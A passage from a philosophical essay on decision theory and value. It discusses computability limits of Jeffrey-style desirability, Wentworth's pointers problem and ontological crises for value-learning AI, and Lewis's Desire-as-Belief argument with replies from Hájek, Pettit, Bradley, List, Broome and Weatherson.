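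The chance of a press on *some* day is the chance, c, that a randomly chosen program halts. This is known as Chaitin's constant, and no machine can calculate it to arbitrary accuracy. A machine that could would also be able to determine which programs run for ever, which is impossible. The desirability of the agent's situation is 10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10, so no machine can calculate that to arbitrary accuracy either. The agent can find better lower limits for c by running more programs for longer, but in general it can't tell how far below c they are.

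The counterexample shows that computable opinions about each day do not guarantee a computable desirability. Demski's agent avoided the problem because its daily probabilities followed a simple pattern. Demski could reply, as he did to another reader, that an agent can't check an infinite sum and that Jeffrey's theory doesn't require it to. The agent could then assign a probability of, say, 0.9 to a press on some day, as long as the daily chances never add up to more than that. Jeffrey's formula allows this because it covers only finitely many propositions at a time. But the agent would then give some probability to a press that happens on some day but not on the first, the second, or any other particular day. Bolker's theorem also includes a continuity condition that seems to rule this out.

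Kosoy also pointed out that preferences like those in the button case can leave an agent with no best plan. Suppose that pressing the button on day n is worth 11 − 1/n, so that day 1 is worth 10, day 2 is worth 10.5, and later days approach 11. Never pressing it is still worth −10. Whichever day the agent picks, the next would be better, but if it keeps waiting for a better day, it gets −10. Demski suggests that such an agent should aim for a limited loss instead of a perfect choice. For example, it could press on day 10, knowing that no other day would have gained it as much as 0.1 more.

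Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps utility functions. The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it judges each option by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it. Kosoy admits that the theory has drawbacks, chiefly its "monotonicity principle". Roughly, under this principle the agent can never regard an additional computation as making things worse, which would be awkward for a planner who wants less suffering. Even so, the theory is evidence that an agent can keep its utility function when its theory of physics changes.

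### The pointers problem

If an agent's preferences are over propositions she can think about, some of those propositions may be about things that do not exist. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asks what it would mean to satisfy the wishes of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. She wants more than to believe that they are happy, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could make her wish come true.

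Wentworth describes people's values as a function of latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly. Trees and other people's moods are examples. People cared about such things long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so the inputs to their evaluations can't be complete physical states. But people also care about how things really are. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily, and her hope is about the friend, even if she never finds out. Wentworth asks how the inputs to people's values can be both the actual state of the world and high-level objects that may not exist.

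Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because the variables in a person's model seem, to that person, to point to things in the world. Some do. "Tree" corresponds to a pattern found all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree tells you something about others. "Ghost" probably corresponds to nothing. Wentworth is mainly concerned with AI systems that try to help people. If such a system uses a person's own model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses a better model, the things she values may not be defined in that model.

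Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), has an example that falls between trees and ghosts. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. If there are five symptoms, a model that connects every pair needs ten links, while a model that connects each symptom to a single hidden variable needs only five. That simplicity could be a good reason to use the hidden variable even if nothing in the world corresponds to it.

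Suppose a woman wants to end depression but can't follow the more complicated model, and an AI understands the symptoms perfectly but has no variable for depression. Demski suggests that the AI should use whatever model tracks depression best *by her own standards*. It shouldn't fall back on her cruder model or aim to convince her that depression is cured. Her standards can favor a model she doesn't understand, just as she can trust a psychiatrist whose theory she doesn't understand to judge how depressed someone is better than she could.

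He also makes the ghost example harder. Suppose a community values honesty, diligence and not murdering one's relatives, and explains these values by saying that they please their ancestors' ghosts. A member who learns that there are no ghosts might keep all her values and drop the explanation. She might drop every value she had explained by ghosts, and keep only things like physical pleasure and dancing. Or she might try to work out which of these values she would have come to hold anyway.

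Jeffrey's theory gives her an answer if she already had preferences about a world without ghosts. Suppose she had always thought it slightly possible that there were no ghosts, and had given "I tell the truth and there are no ghosts" a desirability of 6 and "I lie and there are no ghosts" a desirability of 2. When she becomes certain that there are no ghosts, any proposition that implies they exist drops out of her preferences, and she should still tell the truth. But she may never have thought about a world without ghosts, or she may not trust what she thought. Demski says that she then needs philosophical help, which the formula can't provide.

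In 2011, Peter de Blanc described a similar problem, which he called an "ontological crisis". An agent adopts a new model of the world, but its utility function refers to things that the new model doesn't contain. One response is to match each state of the new model with the states of the old one that behave most like it, and carry over the old utilities. Yudkowsky defends a related principle, which he calls rescuing the utility function. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should go on valuing warm places rather than conclude that nothing was ever really warm.

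Yudkowsky's principle is convincing when something in the new model does most of what the old concept was supposed to do. Moving particles melt ice and make hands feel warm, so the people who valued warmth have lost nothing they cared about. Nothing in the new model does what the ancestors' ghosts were supposed to do, and matching states by how they behave would at best find a poor substitute. Pain could be like either case. If it is a kind of brain activity, someone who learns this is like the people who valued warmth. If the illusionists are right and nothing has phenomenal consciousness, she may be more like the believer in ghosts.

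Jeffrey's theory also has an advantage over reductive utility when physics changes. A person who wants the creature in the marsh to be free from pain can keep the desirability of that proposition when physicists replace particles with fields. She only has to revise the probabilities that connect pain with the new physics. Kosoy's proposal in the discussion of Demski's post has the same advantage. It defines the utility function on ordinary large-scale things from the start, and detailed physics enters only through the agent's beliefs about how those things behave.

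### Further facts in either theory

An ordinary utility function can also include further facts, as U(w, m) does, as long as its sample space consists of pairs of a physical state and a further fact. If we define the desirability of a proposition as the planner's expected utility given that the proposition is true, desirabilities always satisfy Jeffrey's formula. For example, if she is 30% confident that the creature is conscious, "I clear the marsh" has a desirability of −5, the same number she got before.

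The other direction is harder. Demski had heard that one can always construct worlds and a utility function from an agent's desirabilities, but he had not found the construction, and he doubts that the resulting function would always be computable. If he is right, Jeffrey's theory describes more of the agents that a computer could implement. That is a good reason for people who design agents to prefer the theory, but it doesn't bear on whether value depends on anything beyond physics.

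A physicalist can also use Jeffrey's theory without giving up physicalism. She can include "the marsh is beautiful" among her propositions and believe that a sufficiently detailed physical description would make it certain or rule it out. Even an atomless set of propositions can be entirely physical. If each proposition specifies finitely many digits of an infinite physical record, adding another digit always gives a more specific proposition.

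So the planner can't conclude that there are further facts just because such propositions appear in her thinking. Demski's discussion of depression suggests one way they could appear there without any further facts. According to *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, someone who uses a model with a hidden variable treats that variable as an extra fact, which could in principle vary while all the others stayed the same. Suppose the planner has always explained flinching, limping and guarding a wound by a single hidden variable, pain. She will then find it equally easy to imagine a creature that has every physical sign of pain but feels nothing, whether pain is a further fact or only a convenient summary of the signs.

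## Whether wanting something can equal believing it good

David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that wanting a thing exactly as much as one believes it good is incompatible with decision theory. Yet if there are moral facts to be uncertain about, it seems natural that someone who cares about them should want things in this way. If the planner is 40% confident that clearing the marsh would be good, for example, its desirability would be 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

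Lewis was defending Hume's view that beliefs alone never move people to act. His opponents point to cases such as a professor who votes to hire the better candidate, Meane, although she would much rather have Neiss as a colleague. Her belief about what is good seems to have overridden her desires. Lewis replies that she also has a desire, even if a cold one, to hire the best candidate. An anti-Humean could accept this and say that the cold desire just is the belief that hiring Meane would be good, or at least that the two necessarily go together. Lewis tries to refute a precise version of that claim.

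### The thesis and the contradiction

Suppose that outcomes are either good or not, and that all good outcomes are equally good, so that desirability runs from 0 to 1. Write Å (pronounced "A-halo") for the proposition that it would be good for A to be true. The thesis is then:

For every proposition A there is a proposition Å such that, whatever the agent's beliefs, Des(A) = P(Å).

Hájek and Pettit (2004) stress in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the order matters here. The thesis fixes Å first, so Å has to remain the same proposition when the agent learns something and her probabilities change. We would expect this if "clearing the marsh would be good" states a moral fact.

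Now suppose the council will decide about the marsh, and let A be "the council clears the marsh". The planner gives A a probability of 0.5 and Å a probability of 0.4, and she treats them as independent. A colleague who knows whether each is true tells her only that at least one of them is. This rules out one of the four possibilities, and she divides the probabilities of the others by 0.7 so that they add up to 1:

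| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The council clears the marsh, and this is good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| The council clears the marsh, and this isn't good | 0.3 | 3/7 |
| The council doesn't clear it, but clearing it would be good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| The council doesn't clear it, and clearing it wouldn't be good | 0.3 | 0 |

The contradiction follows in five steps:

1. Before the colleague speaks, Des(A) = P(Å) = 0.4, as the thesis requires.
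2. Des(A) is an average over the ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. The colleague has ruled out only a case where A is false, so these weights are still 2/5 and 3/5.
3. The value of each way A could be true hasn't changed either, so Des(A) is still 0.4.
4. P(Å) is now 2/7 + 2/7 = 4/7, or about 0.57.
5. So Des(A) no longer equals P(Å).

If the council is going to clear the marsh, that alone makes the colleague's statement true, so the statement gives the planner no new reason to think clearing the marsh is good. It supports Å only through the possibility that the council leaves the marsh alone.

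The thesis also fails when A and Å are not independent. Suppose the planner trusts the council's judgement, so that P(Å) is 0.4 but P(Å | A) is 0.6. When she learns A, Des(A) stays at 0.4 for the same reasons as before, but P(Å) rises to 0.6. The thesis therefore holds after she learns A only if A and Å are independent, and in that case it fails when she learns "A or Å". She can avoid both problems only if she is already certain about A or about Å.

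Requiring only that desirability be close to the probability of goodness does not help either. If A and Å each start with a probability of 0.1, the colleague's statement raises P(Å) to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, while Des(A) stays at 0.1.

Critics question step 3 most often. Lewis defends it by saying that a fully specified way for A to be true includes the facts about what is good. He imagines a case in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. He says this case would be good, and he values it highly, though he is almost certain it isn't actual. If he changed his mind about whether pain is good, he would change the probability he assigns to the case but not the value. Likewise, the values of U(w, m) don't depend on how likely the agent thinks m is.

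### The probability that A is good, given A

Huw Price suggested replacing P(Å) with P(Å | A), the probability that A is good given that A is true. In the council example, this probability stays at 0.4 after the colleague speaks, so it still matches the desirability of A.

In fact, no evidence can break this version. Let G be the proposition that the outcome is good, and let utility be 1 if G is true and 0 if it isn't. Dividing A into the cases where G is true and where it is false, Jeffrey's formula gives

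Des(A) = P(G | A) × 1 + P(not-G | A) × 0 = P(G | A).

If A is true, then Å and G are equivalent, so this also equals P(Å | A). The calculation works for any probabilities the agent might have, including those she has after learning something new. An agent who cares only about whether the outcome is good therefore always satisfies the conditional version.

In *Desire as Belief II* (1996), Lewis says that this version amounts to a view he calls Desire by Necessity, on which rationality requires everyone to desire the same objective good. He doesn't say that it is inconsistent, but *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) quotes his verdict that it is "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". On Campbell's reconstruction, Lewis's intended opponent holds that a person's beliefs fix her desires, but allows that two rational people with the same evidence could ultimately want different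 things.

This is a fair complaint about whether Price has defended the view Lewis was attacking. But it doesn't apply to an agent who wants the world to be good and isn't sure what goodness requires, because she can satisfy the formula without claiming that every rational person must share her goal.

The conditional version also helps explain why the original thesis fails. If desirability always equals P(G | A), the original thesis needs a fixed proposition whose ordinary probability always equals that conditional probability. Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition can do this except in trivial cases. He was considering the suggestion that the probability of "if A, then B" always equals the probability of B given A.

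Campbell instead argues that if the thesis is true, P(Å) must really be a conditional probability, and that Lewis begged the question by treating A and Å as two independent propositions. Campbell grants that Lewis could rely on his 1976 result instead, but points out that some philosophers dispute it. I don't think his argument saves the thesis. If Å is an ordinary proposition, the planner's colleague can tell her that A or Å is true, and the arithmetic above follows. Otherwise, we need an account of what she believes when she believes that A is good.

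In *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) raises another objection to the conditional version, arguing that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. The calculation with G shows that the conditional version is consistent by itself, so a defender can respond by giving up one of the other conditions.

### Letting "good" change its reference

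Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but argue that anti-Humeans can avoid it by letting the proposition Å vary with the agent's state of mind. In each state, the probability of Å would equal the desirability of A. When the colleague speaks, "clearing the marsh is good" could then express a different proposition, one whose probability is still 0.4.

Some theories of moral language make it less strange to equate wanting something with believing it good. Subjectivists think that "A is good" means "I approve of A", so the claim it expresses depends on who says it and when. Hájek and Pettit argue that many non-cognitivists are committed to a very similar view.

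Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it was too easy. For almost any desirability between 0 and 1, we can find a proposition with that probability, but nothing would make it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply succeeds even if it is easy, and they note that finding a proposition isn't always so easy. For example, after the colleague speaks, the three remaining possibilities have probabilities of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. No combination of these adds up to 0.4, so the planner would need to use another proposition, perhaps about a lottery.

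They also apply the idea to "right". On one version of consequentialism, the right option is the one with the highest expected goodness *by the agent's own lights*, so which option is right changes with her beliefs. This avoids Lewis's proof, but it doesn't make the equation true. Jill, the doctor with one safe drug and two risky ones, is a counterexample. If she knows her own mind, she is certain that the safe drug is right in this sense and that the others aren't, so her probabilities that each drug is right are 1, 0 and 0. On a utility scale from 0 for death to 1 for a complete cure, the drugs' desirabilities are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.5.

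A familiar objection to views on which "good" depends on the speaker is that they make moral disagreement disappear, since one person reports her approval and the other his disapproval. Hájek and Pettit reply that if people assume they are alike, a difference in attitude suggests that somebody has gone wrong, so they still have something to discuss. That may be enough for a subjectivist, but it doesn't help the planner if she is wondering about a moral fact, because her colleague's remark about the council shouldn't change which fact that is.

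### Keeping facts and values apart

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) treat each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state. They allow every combination of the two, because a person who doesn't know the correct moral theory can't rule any out, even if some are impossible. They then assume that the agent's factual and evaluative beliefs are completely independent, and apply the desire-as-belief thesis only to factual propositions.

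The thesis is consistent under these restrictions. If A is purely factual and Å purely evaluative, purely factual evidence never changes P(Å), and both P(Å) and Des(A) stay at 0.4. The colleague's statement mixes fact and value, so Bradley and List don't count it as permitted evidence.

But people do get evidence of the forbidden kind. The planner might reasonably become more confident that clearing the marsh is good when she learns that a council she trusts has decided to clear it. Bradley and List accept that such connections can exist, and say that in those cases we should give up step 3, which assumes that learning something never changes the value of a fully specified outcome.

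They illustrate this with the decathlon. Someone who is poor at sprinting but good at the high jump might prefer worlds where the high jump counts for more in deciding how good an athlete is. If she learned that she would sprint well, she might prefer worlds where sprinting counts for more. This seems right about someone who wants the standards to suit her. But the planner wants a good outcome, rather than hoping that morality will turn out to approve of whatever the council does. For her, the value of a fact and a standard taken together doesn't depend on which combination is likely.

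### Rescaling desirability

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2016) challenges step 3 more directly. On a common reading of Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly news, so its desirability is close to zero. Likewise, as the planner becomes certain of A, the desirability of A approaches that of a tautology, which Jeffrey sets at zero whatever she believes. A's desirability therefore can't stay at 0.4 when she learns A.

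This doesn't save the original thesis. Suppose a tautology always has the same desirability, t, between 0 and 1. Once the planner learns A, Des(A) must equal t, and under the thesis it must also equal P(Å | A). The same goes for every other proposition she might learn, so the probability that saving a child is good, given that someone saves one, would have to equal the probability that a massacre is good, given that someone commits one.

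The change in desirability also comes largely from where we put the zero. Stefánsson and Bradley agree that someone can keep ranking worlds in the same order while the numbers change. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats the fixed zero as a convention that only some authors adopt. It also says that if an outcome settles everything an agent cares about, its utility doesn't depend on her beliefs. On that scale, step 3 is true.

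Stefánsson and Bradley don't defend the original thesis either, because they have a counterexample that doesn't depend on learning. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good for Ann to survive, and just as certain about Bob. If desirability equals the probability of goodness, then "Ann survives" has a desirability close to 1. You want both to survive about twice as much as you want Ann alone to survive, so the desirability of both surviving should be close to 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. The thesis uses one number for both confidence and importance, which is the problem Michael Smith raised for non-cognitivists.

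The conditional version has the same difficulty as long as outcomes are only good or not good. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires things according to their *expected* goodness. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then

Des(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A).

Suppose a world is worth 0 if both friends drown, 5 if only one survives, and 10 if both survive. If Bob has a 10% chance of surviving, "Ann survives" has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5, and "both survive" has a desirability of 10. Broome's formula is Jeffrey's with the possibilities sorted by how good they are, so it can't conflict with Jeffrey's theory. The conditional version is the special case where i is always 1 or 0.

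Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept the formula. They disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is.

Stefánsson and Bradley add that if the desirability of a tautology stays fixed, the propositions Gᵢ must change as the agent learns. This is more like measuring temperature from today's average than like a change in the moral facts. On such a scale, "five degrees warmer" picks out different days as the weather changes. Someone who thinks goodness is objective can use a fixed scale instead.

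### Weatherson changes his mind

Lewis's result seems to threaten the view that an agent should take moral uncertainty into account, because on that view she should do what is most likely to be good, or what has the highest expected goodness. Brian Weatherson, who thinks that moral uncertainty shouldn't guide action, once believed that the result showed the view to be incoherent, but he writes in *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief* (2018) that he "was wrong".

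He explains why with the example of Hero, who has to choose between two acts. Act A has a 50% chance of being good, and act B has a 90% chance. But Hero is so skilled at choosing acts like A that if she does A, we will be certain it was good. She has no such skill with acts like B. Which act should we hope she does?

We should hope for A, since P(Å | A) is 1 and the corresponding probability for B is 0.9. But it would be odd for Hero to choose A *because* her choosing it would be evidence that it was good. She would then hardly be using the skill that made her choice good evidence.

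Weatherson compares this to Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box and leave a second box containing a smaller sum. Taking both boxes is evidence that the closed box is empty, but doesn't cause it to be empty. Evidential decision theorists recommend taking only the closed box, while causal decision theorists recommend taking both because they consider only what an act would cause.

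Someone who takes moral uncertainty into account can follow either approach. If she wants to maximise P(Å | A), she never accepted the equation that Lewis refuted. If she wants to maximise P(Å), she is a kind of causal decision theorist and will reject step 2 of the derivation, which weights the ways A could be true by their probabilities given A. In the council example, suppose that clearing the marsh has no effect on whether clearing it is good. Its causal value is then 0.4 before the colleague speaks and 4/7 afterwards, the same as P(Å). Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, also say that a version of causal decision theory may avoid Lewis's argument. But Weatherson admits that he hasn't found a good general way to interpret Å in a causal theory, and the case of Ann and Bob still shows that two values, good and not good, are not enough.

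Weatherson finds a different puzzle in how an agent learns about morality. Suppose only one descriptive proposition, T, matters. Each world specifies whether T is true and whether things are good, which gives four worlds, and the agent gives each a probability of 1/4. An argument then convinces her that it would be good if T were true. She rules out the world where T is true and things aren't good, and the probability of each of the other three rises to 1/3. Her probability for T has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although the argument had nothing to do with whether T is true.

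She can avoid this if each world also specifies how good things would have been otherwise. There are then eight worlds, because T can be true or false, it can be good or not for T to be true, and it can be good or not for T to be false. If the eight are equally likely, the argument rules out two worlds where T is true and two where it is false, so the probability of T stays at 1/2.

Weatherson dislikes the richer model because it distinguishes between states of mind that lead to the same behaviour. But at least some of these differences would show up once the agent heard a moral argument, since they affect how she revises her other beliefs. We have also been using the richer model, because m in U(w, m) is a principle that evaluates every physical state, not only the actual one.

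### What an agent with moral uncertainty can still want

Nothing in Lewis's derivation depends on Å being about morality. If we replaced "clearing the marsh would be good" with "clearing the marsh would make me happy", the colleague's statement would still raise the new sentence's probability from 0.4 to 4/7. The theorem therefore gives us no reason to doubt that there are moral facts, or that an agent's utility can depend on them. Graham Oddie, by contrast, holds that Lewis's argument would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value if it were sound, though he thinks it isn't.

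If the planner follows Jeffrey's formula and the values of fully specified outcomes stay the same, she can't have, for every A, a belief with fixed content whose strength always equals the strength of her desire for A. How much she wants A depends on how good she expects things to be if A is true, and evidence can change that expectation without changing how likely she thinks A is to be good, or change the likelihood without changing the expectation.

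Even when her beliefs stay the same, the desirability of an option need not be the probability that it is good. In the earlier case, clearing the marsh was worth either 10 or −40, and leaving it alone was worth 0. If we rescale these values so that −40 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, leaving the marsh alone has a desirability of 0.8. But she may be certain how good leaving it alone would be, and she need not be 80% confident of anything.
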